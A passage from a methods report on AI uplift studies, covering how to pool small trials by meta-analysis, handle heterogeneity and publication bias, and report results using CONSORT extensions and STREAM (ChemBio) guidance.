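Suppose three studies with 12 teams per arm estimate that AI adds 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 points. Each estimate has a standard error of 0.37, and the p-values are 0.19, 0.12 and 0.07. A reader who counts significant results would find none and might conclude that AI doesn't help.

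Meta-analysis combines the estimates instead of counting results, and gives more weight to precise studies:

pooled effect = sum of (estimate / standard error²) / sum of (1 / standard error²)

The pooled effect is 0.6 points, with a standard error of 0.21 (one divided by the square root of the sum of the weights) and a p-value of about 0.005. Together, the three "null" results are fairly strong evidence of uplift.

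This calculation assumes that all three studies estimate the same effect. If they used different models or scenarios, the true effects probably differ. If those effects have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the standard error of their average rises to 0.36, and the 95% interval runs from about −0.1 to +1.3. Three studies are too few to estimate that standard deviation well, so researchers should show how the result changes across a range of assumed values.

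Studies that use different scoring scales are harder to combine. Researchers often divide each effect by the standard deviation of the scores, but the result then depends on how noisy the judging was. In the running example, an effect of half a point is 0.56 standard deviations with four judges per plan but 0.44 with one. Studies that share a scale and a set of reference plans would avoid this problem.

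Pooling also works only if researchers publish their unexciting results. It also fails if companies release only the studies in which a model looked harmless, because the combined estimate will be precise but understate what AI access adds. Registering every study before it starts would at least let outsiders count the unpublished ones.

### What to report

Medical researchers have worked out most of what such a study should publish. CONSORT is their standard checklist for reporting randomized trials, and its extensions cover the designs in this report.

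| Design | Main additions in the CONSORT extension |
|---|---|
| Cluster | Why the researchers randomized groups; how many groups and people they assigned, lost and analyzed; the ICC for each primary outcome |
| Crossover | Numbers in each order and period; how the researchers dealt with carryover; results based on comparisons within the same unit |
| Factorial | Whether the researchers expected an interaction; the estimated interaction and its uncertainty |
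| Stepped-wedge | A diagram of who switched when; how the analysis allowed for changes over time |

A plan score has no ICC, so a team study should instead report the standard deviation between teams in each arm and the reliability of the judges. For tests taken individually, Billot and colleagues recommend reporting a confidence interval with the ICC.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* includes an appendix with preliminary advice on uplift studies, drawn from interviews with people who had run them. The paper's 28 criteria apply to automated tests of models rather than experiments on people, and CONSORT was not written for AI. The appendix recommends that researchers disclose how they chose the task and recruited participants, what AI experience and training those participants had, which models the study used, and whether safeguards were on. It also recommends that they report the steps taken to prevent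 rule-breaking and any notable cases of it.

Some details of an attack-planning exercise are too sensitive to publish. *STREAM (ChemBio)* suggests, for its own criteria, giving such details to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and publishing a statement from that party. Researchers can usually publish the team scores, because a number from 1 to 9 doesn't reveal how a plan works. A 24-row table of each team's arm, block, practice score and final score would let others repeat the main analysis and include the study in a later meta-analysis.
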